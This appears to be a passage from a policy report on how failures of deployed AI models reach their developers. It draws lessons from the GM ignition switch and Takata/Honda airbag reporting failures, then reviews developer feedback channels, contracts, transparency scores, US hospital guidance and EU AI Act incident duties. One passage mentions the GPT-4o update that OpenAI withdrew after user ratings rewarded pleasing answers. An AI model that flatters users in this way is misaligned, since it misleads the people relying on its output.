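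It also doesn't explain the final delay, because by May 2012 GM had enough evidence for a recall without knowing about the redesign. That March, engineers visited a scrapyard to look for electrical faults, and one of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. They measured the force with scales bought from a fishing shop. One engineer then searched GM's records, found the old complaints and the 2005 bulletin, and told his boss the next day that the switch was probably to blame. In May, a second visit with better equipment showed that most switches from model years 2003 to 2007 turned with less force than GM's specification required. The engineers then knew which cars were dangerous, even though they couldn't explain why later ones were safe.

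### The twenty months after GM knew

According to prosecutors, GM knew about the defect by the spring of 2012, so it missed the five-day deadline for notifying NHTSA by about 20 months. During that time, GM's staff discussed the switch in meetings outside the formal recall process. They wanted an affordable repair, enough spare parts and a complete explanation for NHTSA before announcing anything. In June 2013, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt hit trees and the driver's airbag did not inflate.

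In October 2012, GM told NHTSA that its recall process was methodical and efficient, and did not mention the switch. In November 2013, two days after the switch entered that process, GM told NHTSA that such cases took an average of 13 days to reach a recall decision, but GM took 87 days to reach one for the switch.

Valukas blamed the whole delay on incompetence and neglect and found no cover-up. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his report a corporate defence against criminal charges and complained that it ignored early-warning reports of deaths dating back to 2004. Valukas had an interest in the matter, since his law firm worked for GM and prosecutors addressed their 2015 agreement with the company to him and two colleagues. Ignorance still explains most of what happened before 2011, because GM gained little from leaving a fault in its cars that cost a dollar to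 fix, but it is a poor explanation for the deliberate removal of "stall" from the bulletin or the silence after the spring of 2012.

GM admitted in 2015 that it had failed to disclose the ignition switch defect and had misled consumers, and it forfeited $900 million. Prosecutors charged it with concealing facts from NHTSA and with wire fraud. They could not charge it just for missing the five-day deadline to report the defect, because Congress had set no criminal penalty for that. They agreed to drop the case after three years if GM kept to the terms.

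The first recall notice covered 619,122 cars, according to NHTSA's *Special Order* (2014). GM soon added other models, bringing the total to about 2.6 million (Los Angeles Times, *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*). In March 2014 it also recalled later cars built with the stronger switch, presumably because the old switch had the same part number and a garage could have fitted one as a replacement.

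GM first linked 13 deaths to the faulty ignition switch and later acknowledged 15. Its compensation fund accepted 124 death claims and 275 injury claims out of 4,343, according to the fund's final report, which Autoblog (2015) reproduced. GM's count is probably too low because it includes only crashes in which the switch may have stopped the front airbags from inflating, which leaves out any death caused by the loss of steering or brakes alone. The fund's count may be too high because the fund aimed to pay quickly and did no engineering analysis of whether the switch had caused a particular crash.

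### What NHTSA received

GM hid its conclusion from NHTSA, but NHTSA had much of the underlying evidence. The best account is a 2015 audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts*. Between 2003 and the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints from owners of the models that GM later recalled, about 15,600 field reports from people other than dealers, and about 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries. Most of these probably had nothing to do with the switch, but some described the fault exactly. The table shows five of them and the headings under which GM or NHTSA's contractors filed them.

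| Date | What NHTSA received | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | An Ion owner's complaint that the engine cut out three times when a knee hit the keys | Headlight switch; "unknown or other" |
| March 2005 | A GM employee's report that a Cobalt stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | GM's bulletin to dealers about keys that turn by accident | Steering |
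| May 2007 | A GM employee's report that a Pontiac Solstice switched off several times in the same way | Electrical |
| June 2007 | Papers on a fatal Cobalt crash, including a state trooper's report that blamed the switch for the airbag failure | None of the listed parts |

GM chose from 24 vehicle headings when it filed reports, while an average car may have more than 15,000 components. NHTSA's staff said, for example, that a company could reasonably file an airbag part inside a seat under airbags, seats or electrical system. When manufacturers asked which heading to use, NHTSA left the decision to them. A single fault could therefore add one or two reports to the counts under several headings without making any count look unusual.

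The trooper's report was NHTSA's best chance to catch the defect. In October 2006 two teenagers died in Wisconsin when their Cobalt hit some trees. The trooper who reconstructed the crash wrote that the switch "appears to have been in the accessory position", which had stopped the airbags from inflating. The trooper also found five complaints on NHTSA's own website about Cobalts that switched off while moving, and connected them with the crash. GM's engineers had missed the link that the trooper found by carefully examining one crash and searching public complaints.

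Two NHTSA employees reviewed the papers in 2007, and neither recorded the trooper's finding. One noted the position of the key but decided that the airbags had failed because of the long delay between the car's first and last impacts. A separate NHTSA team had investigated the same crash and concluded in April 2007 that the switch was a possible cause. The defects office told the auditors that its staff had not reviewed that report.

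### Why NHTSA did not investigate

In September 2007 a member of NHTSA's staff proposed an investigation of airbag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November. Its members believed that the airbags had not inflated because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road, a view that the Inspector General attributes to a flawed understanding of how airbags work. NHTSA's head of enforcement, who was not on the panel, thought the case was "one we want to jump on". The panel asked for someone to keep monitoring the problem, but the employee assigned to do so left NHTSA in 2008 and no one took over the task.

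The panel had also heard that the rate of airbag complaints was similar to that of comparable cars. In 2010 another employee considered reviving the proposal but gave up because the complaint rate was falling. Complaints were a poor measure of this fault, because drivers who die cannot file them and survivors may not know whether the airbag should have inflated. When NHTSA compared 22 models with possible airbag problems in 2011, the Cobalt ranked only 15th for complaints, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries.

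NHTSA's handling of complaints made such mistakes likely. In 2014 one employee did the first check on nearly 78,000 complaints, or about 330 each working day. He spent half the day on other duties, so he had well under a minute for each complaint. He passed about 10% to eight specialists and set the rest aside. Between the start of 2013 and the recall, NHTSA received 926 complaints about the GM cars. The employee passed on 27, including 11 that alleged a front airbag had failed to inflate, and the specialists pursued none of those 11.

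The statistical tests were little help because NHTSA had not worked out a baseline, the results it should expect if no car had a defect. Suppose it receives 7,200 counts a quarter, covering 300 models under 24 headings. A test that flags the most extreme 1% will produce 72 alarms even if every count is due to chance. Without a baseline, the staff cannot tell which alarms deserve attention. One test gave different results when staff ran it twice on the same data, although its developer said it should not. The people who interpreted the results told the auditors they had no training in statistics.

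Some reports went unread because of their file format. In the spring of 2012, GM started sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's software for sorting field reports could not read. Before the recall, NHTSA staff looked at only one of 13 later reports on Cobalt airbags that may have involved the switch. They discovered the format problem only after the recall.

NHTSA also had little idea of what manufacturers were leaving out. The head of its defects office told the auditors that it relied on the "honor system". The law allowed NHTSA to inspect companies' records to check their early-warning reports, but it had never done so. Its staff knew that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire". NHTSA asked for the documents behind the counts about 23 times a year between 2006 and 2009, but about four times a year between 2010 and 2014, as its workload grew.

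The auditors did not examine whether GM had sent NHTSA everything it should have, but the information NHTSA already had in November 2007 seems to have been enough to justify an investigation. About 70% of the investigations NHTSA opened in 2011 and 2012 ended in a recall. If an investigation had started in 2007 and led to a recall within two years, the recall would have come more than four years earlier. If GM had obeyed the five-day rule in 2012, it would have come about 20 months earlier. NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations, but the Inspector General's 2023 audit still found late investigations and missing priority scores.

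### Takata's false test results

An airbag's inflator is a metal canister in which a chemical burns to produce gas. Takata used ammonium nitrate, which can burn too violently after exposure to extreme heat or moisture, burst the canister and fire pieces of metal at the driver (Michigan Public, 2017). By 2017 the airbags had led to the largest recall in automotive history and killed 16 people worldwide, a number that has since risen.

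Takata sold the inflators to many carmakers and had to persuade each of them that the product met its specifications. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Takata admitted to giving its customers false and manipulated test data from 2000 to 2015. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Takata to Pay $1 Billion Plead Guilty* says the company omitted, for example, that some inflators had ruptured during testing. FenderBender's *Takata, U.S. Justice Department announce $1 billion plea* reported that a grand jury also indicted three former Takata executives, who were accused of routinely fabricating or removing test results.

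Takata's executives kept withholding the true test results from customers even after inflators began to rupture in cars on the road. Employees discussed the falsified reports in emails and conversations. The U.S. Department of Justice found that senior executives had known about the reports for years, but that Takata disciplined nobody until 2015.

Takata's false test results would have affected how a carmaker interpreted its own accidents. If an inflator burst in one of its cars, the engineers would compare the accident with tests that appeared to show a sound design, and they could reasonably suspect a bad batch or an unusual crash. They could not directly see the test failures, or ruptures in other companies' cars. Takata knew about its test failures and about ruptures on the road, so it was in the best position to recognise a common cause. But because it made original parts, the early-warning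 rules required it to send NHTSA very little.

Prosecutors treated the carmakers as victims. Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud for deceiving them, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* divided about $1 billion as follows:

- $850 million for carmakers
- $125 million for people whom the airbags had injured or would injure
- $25 million as a fine

Safety Research & Strategies (2017), a firm that investigates product safety, disputes this account. It points out that by 2009 Honda knew of 11 ruptures and one death, and that another driver died on Christmas Eve that year after a minor collision. Recalls followed in stages, and the explanation of the cause kept changing. The firm argues that this gave carmakers ample warning, but they kept buying the inflators, and by 2015 Takata had 22% of the world airbag market.

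The objection is strong in Honda's case. Eleven ruptures of a device that should never rupture were enough to show Honda that its drivers were in danger, even without accurate test data. The false data may still have affected the size of the recalls. A carmaker that thought the design was sound would recall only the bad batch, whereas knowing about ruptures in testing would have given it reason to doubt every inflator of that type. The prosecutors' account is more convincing for a carmaker that had seen only one or two ruptures.

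### The claims that Honda did not report

Honda also failed to include 1,729 claims of death or injury in its early-warning reports between 2003 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015). Only eight of those claims involved ruptured Takata inflators, but ruptures were so rare that eight more could have made the problem look more serious.

NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement that Honda signed in December 2014, gives mostly mundane reasons for Honda's omissions. Staff sometimes did not enter the date a claim arrived, and the system then left that claim out of the report. Coding errors caused other omissions. Honda had also decided that certain third-party documents did not count as "notice" of a death or injury, which NHTSA told it was wrong. It also left out several kinds of warranty claim, such as repairs it had paid for out of goodwill. These failures look more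 like bad bookkeeping than a plan to hide the ruptures, though Honda chose the narrow reading of "notice", and that reading reduced the number of reports.

NHTSA could have found the gap much earlier. The Inspector General describes a manufacturer, unnamed but evidently Honda, whose early-warning data did not match the deaths and injuries it had reported in connection with an airbag recall. Two NHTSA employees called the company about the mismatch in late 2011 or early 2012. The company never fully explained it to them, and NHTSA took no action until the company reported the omission itself in October 2014.

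Honda paid $70 million in two penalties of $35 million, each the legal maximum. The first was for failing to report deaths and injuries, and came to about $20,000 per missing claim. The second was for failing to submit warranty claims and related reports. NHTSA also gave Honda 30 days to identify any unreported incident in which a front inflator had ruptured, whether or not the car came from a humid region.

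### What the two cases mean for AI models

These cases are well documented because they ended in deaths, lawsuits and prosecutions, so they are better evidence of how reporting can fail than of how often it does. The table separates failures to send information from failures to use it, and lists some measures that might have helped.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What might have caught it sooner |
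|---|---|---|
| Takata altered its test results | Sent false information | Tests by the carmakers or an independent laboratory |
| Honda left out 1,729 claims | Did not send | A comparison with Honda's other records |
| GM waited 20 months to notify NHTSA | Did not send | An inspection of GM's files |
| GM's investigators did not know about the redesign | Did not find information in the company's own files | A new part number |
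| NHTSA's reviewers passed over the trooper's finding | Did not act | Reviewers who understood airbags |
| GM's .docx reports went unread | Did not read | An alert when the software cannot read a file |

The law already required Honda and GM to report the information they left out, so another reporting duty alone would not have solved the problem. In the last three rows, the organisation that needed the information already had it.

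For AI models, the main lesson of the GM case is the danger of unannounced changes. When the host moves the hospital's AI scribe to a new version without changing its address, it does roughly what GM's engineer did when he kept the same part number. The hospital may look for the cause of the missing allergies in the microphones or the doctors' habits, just as GM's investigators looked for an electrical fault. A version identifier, which labels the exact model that was running, would let the hospital compare the scribe's notes from before and after the change.

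The GM engineer's change to the switch was also a repair, which made new cars safer but left about two million older ones as they were. A model developer can likewise fix a fault in its next version without telling the vendors that still use the old one. Once a developer has fixed a fault that could hurt someone, it has good reason to believe the earlier version is unsafe, and it should tell those vendors.

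GM's engineers classified the ignition fault by what the driver noticed, a stall, and never revised the label when people began to die. A software vendor could easily make the same mistake with an AI scribe. It might file a blank allergy line as a complaint about the quality of notes because its staff do not know that a ward pharmacist relies on that line. The hospital does know, so its report should state what could happen to the patient, and the vendor should reconsider its rating when new information arrives.

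The Takata case shows the risk of sending reports only to the company that made the product. A model developer, like Takata, is in the best position both to discover a common fault and to keep quiet about it. If vendors report only to the developer, none of them can tell whether the developer has received one complaint or 500. Sending a copy to a regulator or a shared database would give someone else the chance to notice a common fault. Vendors can also do more of their own testing than carmakers could, because running 1,000 recorded consultations through a model is cheap and destroys nothing.

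Honda's missing claims suggest that the developer should also pay attention when a vendor reports no failures. A vendor that handles a million consultations a month and never reports a failure may have an unusually good product, or its reporting form may discard any report that lacks a date. The developer can usually find out which if it keeps asking until the vendor answers.

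## How failure reports reach model developers in practice today

Suppose the scribe's vendor has received the hospital's report of the missing penicillin allergy and wants to pass it on to the model developer. The vendor can send it to several places, but developers set up most of them for other purposes, such as catching misuse or finding security holes.

| Channel | What it mainly carries | What would happen to the allergy report |
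|---|---|---|
| Usage logs and classifiers | Signs of misuse | The note looks harmless, so nothing flags it |
| Support tickets and account managers | Outages, errors and complaints from paying customers | It probably arrives, if the vendor buys directly from the developer |
| Feedback buttons | Ratings and comments on single answers | The doctor sees the vendor's button, if there is one |
| Safety and security forms | Dangerous outputs and ways round safeguards | It arrives, but may look like an ordinary mistake |
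| Bug bounties | Security flaws, in return for money | It is probably out of scope |
| Cloud hosts | Complaints from the host's own customers | It reaches the host, which may not pass it on |
| Public repositories | Bugs in models that anyone can download | Anyone can read it, so it can't include the patient's details |

### What each channel is good for

A developer that runs its own model can log requests and search the logs with *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed the practices of 12 model providers as of November 2024 for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups. They found that companies that keep control of their models search mainly for breaches of their own usage policies. A developer can run classifiers only on the traffic it is allowed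 to read.

Anthropic also has a tool called Clio, which analyses how people use its models while protecting their privacy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls the company a leader on usage data, partly because it published findings from a million consumer conversations. A developer might learn from such a tool that customers are writing clinical notes, but probably not that the notes leave out information.

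At least seven of the 12 providers that Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed had published a way to send feedback, such as an email address, a form or a community forum. Google takes feedback inside its Gemini app, and Meta has a form for reporting bad outputs from its Llama models. A feedback button works best in the developer's own app, where the software can attach the conversation. A doctor who uses the scribe sees only the vendor's screen, so the vendor would have to add a button and decide which complaints to forward. Ratings can also mislead, because users tend to reward answers that please them. The hospital's doctors, for example, might well have given the shorter notes a thumbs-up. This tendency contributed to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

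A business customer would most naturally report a failure through a support ticket or, if the account is large, a named manager at the developer. The customer can attach examples and ask what the developer did with them. Neither Pratt and Tanjaya nor Wan and colleagues assessed this channel, so it is hard to say how often a ticket about wrong output reaches the people who train the model. The nearest evidence is Chen and colleagues' finding that Microsoft resolved reports from people more slowly than alerts from monitors.

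Security flaws have the most settled reporting procedure. Developers generally follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately and gives it time to repair the flaw before publishing. Some also run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. OpenAI has published detailed rules for its AI bug bounty, while Anthropic left out key terms, according to Wan and colleagues. These procedures suit flaws that an attacker could exploit. When the scribe leaves out an allergy, no attacker is involved, so a security team might reasonably close the report as a quality issue.

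A vendor that rents the model from a cloud host will usually complain to the host, because it pays the host. The host hears from many customers, so it is well placed to notice a pattern. But Pratt and Tanjaya point out that hosts may lack the agreements needed to coordinate feedback legally.

Some developers publish *open weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Users of these models can report problems on the public sites that hold the files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Other users can then add their own cases, which private channels don't allow. This would help with a fault that shows up differently at a hospital, an insurer and a law firm. But a vendor can't post a patient's consultation on a public site, and the developer doesn't have to answer.

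People who report flaws often can't tell what happened to their reports. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the researcher Shayne Longpre complains that people either email flaws to the developer, "never to be seen again", or shame the company on social media. Longpre was promoting an alternative that uses a standard form and a central clearing house, and gives no count of lost reports. But the complaint fits the Partnership on AI's review, in which few providers explained how they followed up on feedback.

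### What the contracts ask for

A developer could write a duty to report harmful failures into its contract with the vendor, but standard reporting clauses mostly cover other matters. For example, Google Cloud's terms have long required customers to tell Google promptly about unauthorised use of their accounts, such as someone logging in with a stolen password. That clause doesn't require them to report a faulty clinical note written by a model.

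Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1 comes closer. It asks people to report bugs and other problems that could lead to a breach of the policy, and lists where to send them. But it does not require them to report, and a missing allergy would only loosely fit the problems it describes.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms let each company use a customer's feedback without owing the customer anything for it. These clauses don't oblige the vendor to report the missing allergy, or the developer to reply, investigate or fix anything. Developers revise their terms often and large customers negotiate their own, so a vendor has to check the contract it signed.

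Developers are much more thorough in specifying what customers may do with a model. All 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed had published their terms of use and lists of permitted and prohibited uses. The researchers note that terms of use also set out who is liable for what, which helps a developer defend itself in court. Theirs is the most detailed comparison of these companies, but none of the 100 items they scored covers whether a developer requires its customers to report failures.

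Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models commit to telling deployers where to report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed by the time of Wan and colleagues' study, but Meta had not.

### What the developer cannot see

Whichever channel the vendor uses, the developer may have no record of the failure. Under a *zero-data-retention* contract, the developer does not store the customer's prompts and outputs after the model has answered. If the vendor reports a bad note ten days later, it has to supply the consultation and the note, which both contain a patient's medical history. The vendor could remove the patient's name and other identifying details, or recreate the failure with an invented patient. But if the fault depends on exactly how the real patient mentioned penicillin, the invented case will not reproduce it.

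When a cloud host resells a model, the developer often can't see which businesses use it or what prompts they send. Wan and colleagues report that even IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed that they lack key information from deployers about how much their models are used and for what purposes.

The vendor may also have *fine-tuned* the model, or trained it further on the vendor's own examples. If those examples were notes by doctors who seldom filled in the allergy line, the vendor may have taught the model to leave it blank. The developer can't tell from a bad note alone whether the original model has the same fault. The vendor can help by running the same consultations through the original model and sending both sets of notes.

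The developer of an open-weight model may not know that a hospital is using it, because a vendor can download the model and run it on private machines without sending the developer any logs. Pratt and Tanjaya conclude that monitoring such use through logs is not technically feasible at present. None of the 12 providers they reviewed, seven of which offered open models, had adopted watermarks or other identifiers to track use. If a hospital group runs an open model itself for privacy, the developer will therefore not learn of failures unless the group reports them.

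### What developers disclose

Both reviews of developers' practice rely mainly on what the companies choose to disclose. Pratt and Tanjaya assessed how many of the 12 providers had adopted each practice on a list. The following practices are the most relevant to failure reports.

| Practice | Providers that had adopted it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Disclosing a way to give feedback | 7 to 12 |
| Monitoring for incidents and breaches of policy | 4 to 6 |
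| Sharing summaries of incidents and breaches | 1 to 3, or only partial adoption |
| Explaining how they follow up feedback | 1 to 3, or only partial adoption |
| Systematically reporting incidents to a third party | 0 |

The ratings are two years old and don't measure the quality of a practice. A company that follows up every complaint but never says so publicly would score badly. Still, the ratings drop steeply from the first row to the fourth. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason for it, such as collecting feedback to train their models. They also found no agreed organisation or database for analysing what happens after release, which they contrast with NHTSA's national sample of police-reported car crashes.

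Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on what they had disclosed by 2025. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. Seven items concern monitoring after release:

- a bug bounty;
- a process for reporting flaws;
- a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers;
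- disclosure of major security incidents;
- disclosure of misuse;
- coordination with governments;
- a way to send feedback, with a summary of what users sent.

Another five items concern usage data.

| Developer | Monitoring after release, out of 7 | Usage data, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 7 | 4 |
| Writer | 6 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 3 |
| Amazon | 4 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 0 |
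| Meta | 2 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | 3 | 1.2 |

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on monitoring. Microsoft declined to take part.

A high score doesn't always mean that a developer knows how its models behave in use. The researchers could give a point to a company that admitted it lacked some information and named whoever had it, so IBM's and Writer's high marks for usage data may partly reflect their admitting what they don't know. A developer could also earn all seven points for monitoring and still leave most customers' reports unread. None of the items measures how many failure reports arrive from businesses, or how many lead to a change in the model.

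All 13 companies published a log of changes to their models, but at least six, including Amazon and Meta, had not published how they number and retire versions. Wan and colleagues warn that customers may then struggle to make sure they are using the right version. A vendor may also be unable to tell the developer which version produced the bad note.

### What software companies do when a model fails

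Much less is known about the companies that would have to send the reports. The most useful study is *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, by Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025). They interviewed 16 people who build software on models that somebody else trained, surveyed another 86, and sorted 874 cases from the public AI Incident Database by type of failure. About half of the cases involved an unreliable model, which is the same broad kind of problem as the scribe's.

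The researchers asked interviewees what they would do next after finding a safety problem in a system already in use. From the answers about practice, they drew up a list of 15 activities. People rewrote the prompt, filtered the output, retrained the model on better data or switched to another one, but telling the model's developer is not on the list. One interviewee's team began by checking whether it had made a mistake in its own fine-tuning. These repairs are sensible, but each helps only one company's customers. Half of the interviewees also said they relied on the companies that supply models to follow good safety practice, which would be easier for those companies if their customers told them about failures.

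The 15 activities summarise 100 more detailed codes, so one or two people may have mentioned contacting a developer in passing. The survey can't resolve this, because it covered only activities that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. It does show that many software companies hear from their users. Collecting feedback on safety had the lowest average of the eight surveyed activities, 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 4, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. But when the concern was the model's behaviour, about three-quarters collected feedback regularly or as a priority. If that is typical, more reports probably get lost between the vendor and the developer than between the user and the vendor.

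The sample isn't a close match for hospital software. The researchers recruited 11 of the 16 interviewees through Hugging Face, after contacting 667 people there. Someone who downloads a free model there has no account manager to contact. Only two interviewees worked on systems whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage. A vendor with hospital contracts and a paid account at the developer may well report more often, though no one seems to have surveyed this.

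Pratt and Tanjaya describe the same gap from the developers' side. Participants in their project often complained of "finger-pointing" because nobody has agreed on who is responsible for each step between the user and the model provider.

### American hospitals and their vendors

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025, gives American hospitals written guidance on reporting AI failures. It comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals create a process for reporting adverse events and continuing errors to their own leaders and to vendors, "as appropriate". It also recommends a two-way channel, so that the vendor hears about local problems and the hospital hears about changes to the model. If the scribe's vendor had passed on the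 host's notice, the hospital could have checked its notes more closely in the first week and might have prevented the harm.

The guidance also recommends reporting confidentially to an independent body that can share lessons with other hospitals. These reports can include near misses, and one of the guidance's examples is a tool that performs much worse after an update. The error the pharmacist caught would qualify both as a near miss and as a drop in performance after an update.

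But the guidance is voluntary, and its advice on monitoring is weak for a case like this one. Under the guidance, hospitals should match their monitoring to the risk, and periodic checks seem to be enough for administrative and documentation tools. A hospital could easily classify an AI scribe as a documentation tool, although a missing allergy in a note can be as dangerous as a bad recommendation.

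The other weakness is that the guidance doesn't ask hospitals to find out whether the vendor forwards reports to the company that trained the model. The guidance already tells hospitals to discuss responsibility for monitoring in the contract, so when they buy the tool they could add a clause that requires the vendor to forward any failure it can't trace to its own software and to tell the hospital how the company answered.

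Under the confidential route, the independent body receives the report without patients' details, and other hospitals don't learn which hospital sent it. That makes staff more willing to report, but a developer that learned of the case this way might have nobody to ask for the prompt or which version was used.

Signs of uptake have been slow to appear. In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly, and the coalition released detailed accompanying playbooks, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman says the playbooks cover oversight of outside vendors. The certification applies to how a hospital governs its use of AI, not to any particular product.

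Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first in the country to earn the certificate. Healthcare Dive reported that the network had been refining its AI systems for years, so it was probably better prepared than most. The trade magazine 24x7, which is written for hospital equipment staff, reported that the Joint Commission had planned the programme for more than 22,000 accredited organisations. The number of certificates will be a poor guide to how much hospitals report, because a hospital can have a good written process and still send its vendors no reports. The Joint Commission would learn more by asking how many reports each hospital sent last year and how many got an answer.

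The independent route also opened further in August 2026, when the patient-safety organisation ECRI began accepting AI errors in its reporting network (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). If several hospitals report that the same AI scribe left out allergies, ECRI could spot the pattern before any of them did. For the model to change, though, ECRI or one of the hospitals would still have to tell the vendor, and the vendor would have to tell the developer.

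## What the law requires deployers to tell developers

In most places a company that sees an AI product fail has no legal duty to tell the company that made it. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which requires some deployers to tell their supplier when an AI system causes serious harm. But that supplier is often not the model's developer, and the duty won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. American laws on AI incidents mostly bind developers, not deployers.

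The EU duty covers *high-risk* AI systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that EU law already regulates and that an independent body must assess before sale.

### The deployer's duty in the EU

Article 26(5) of the Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to monitor it and pass relevant information to the *provider*, the company that sells the system under its own name. For the AI scribe, the provider is the software vendor. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor, and then the importer or distributor and the national authority. If it can't reach the vendor, the hospital takes over the vendor's duty to report to the authority.

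Another rule in the same paragraph applies before anyone is hurt. If the hospital has reason to think the scribe may endanger patients even when doctors use it as instructed, it must tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay. This rule is the closest the Act comes to requiring reports of near misses, and the pharmacist's near miss could well trigger it. But the hospital would also have to stop using the scribe, so it has a strong motive to decide that one blank allergy line isn't enough evidence of danger.

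Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the European Commission to publish guidance on this monitoring by 2 September 2027. The Commission was originally supposed to write a binding template, but the amendment made the template voluntary so that companies could fit their monitoring to the way they work.

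### What counts as a serious incident

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The European Commission had until August 2025 to explain them. It published a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and does not appear to have issued a final version.

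The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. It gives the example of an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. A similar case would be an AI system that omits a patient's allergy and leads a doctor to prescribe penicillin.

Under the draft, serious harm to health includes anything that puts a patient in hospital or keeps them there longer, as well as unplanned treatment to prevent a life-threatening illness or lasting damage. The man with hives is therefore a borderline case, probably serious if doctors kept him in overnight but probably not if the rash faded after a tablet.

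The vendor might also argue that the doctor was at fault, because the draft excludes harm from "unexpected errors by the system-users". That argument looks weak here, because it is easy to foresee that a busy doctor will sign a note that reads well, and the draft's own examples include doctors misled by an AI system.

The draft sets its highest threshold for reporting breaches of fundamental rights. The Act's definition does not use the word "serious" for these breaches, but the European Commission wants reports only of those that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. It reasons that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action. A single case of a recruitment tool rejecting an applicant because of her ethnicity would then go unreported, even though it may be the first sign of many such rejections.

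### Deadlines for the vendor

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the vendor to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The report is due immediately once the vendor has found a likely link to its system, and within these limits:

- 2 days for critical infrastructure, or for a serious incident that also harms the collective interests of people in several EU countries;
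- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for anything else.

The vendor can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

It isn't quite clear when the time limit begins. Under the Act, the limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, which might mean that the vendor's 15 days can start while only the hospital knows. Under the Commission's draft, it runs from when the vendor itself becomes aware. The more natural reading of the Act is that the deployer's knowledge matters when the deployer has to make the report itself.

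The vendor must inform the authority before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. The draft counts software updates and changes to settings as alterations. The rule would have been useful in the GM case, where a redesigned part hid the cause for years. But it doesn't bind the cloud host, which could therefore retire the faulty version of the model during the investigation.

### Most of the duties have not started

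In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, saying that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers of the most capable models report serious incidents (Article 55) | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Vendors report serious incidents to national authorities (Article 73) | August 2026 |
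| Deployers inform vendors, for listed uses such as recruitment (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployers inform vendors, for regulated products such as medical devices (Article 26) | 2 August 2028 |

The requirement in the second row has little practical effect yet. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, but lawmakers postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Probably no provider will have to report under Article 73 until December 2027.

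A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Union's amending regulation does not specify whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, a vendor could sell the same scribe for years on a series of different models without coming under the duty.

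### From the vendor to the developer

Even if the rules were already in force and the hospital told the vendor about the allergy, no article of the Act would require the vendor to tell the developer. The vendor, as provider of the *system*, reports to a national authority, while the developer, as provider of the *model* inside it, reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

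Article 25 comes closest to connecting them. It requires the vendor of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any company that supplies a component. The agreement has to specify the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. This information goes from the developer to the vendor, while a failure report has to go the other way. But the vendor has to investigate serious incidents and usually can't examine the model. If the agreement gives it a right to the developer's help, the developer will learn about the failure when the vendor asks for that help.

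Article 25 also covers companies that turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to screen job applicants. The company becomes the provider, and the original supplier has to cooperate with it. But the supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and one sentence in its terms of use might be enough.

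The 2026 amendments added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that breach these duties. The amendments also allow the Commission to relax Article 25 for medical devices and some other regulated products if the laws on those products protect people equally well.

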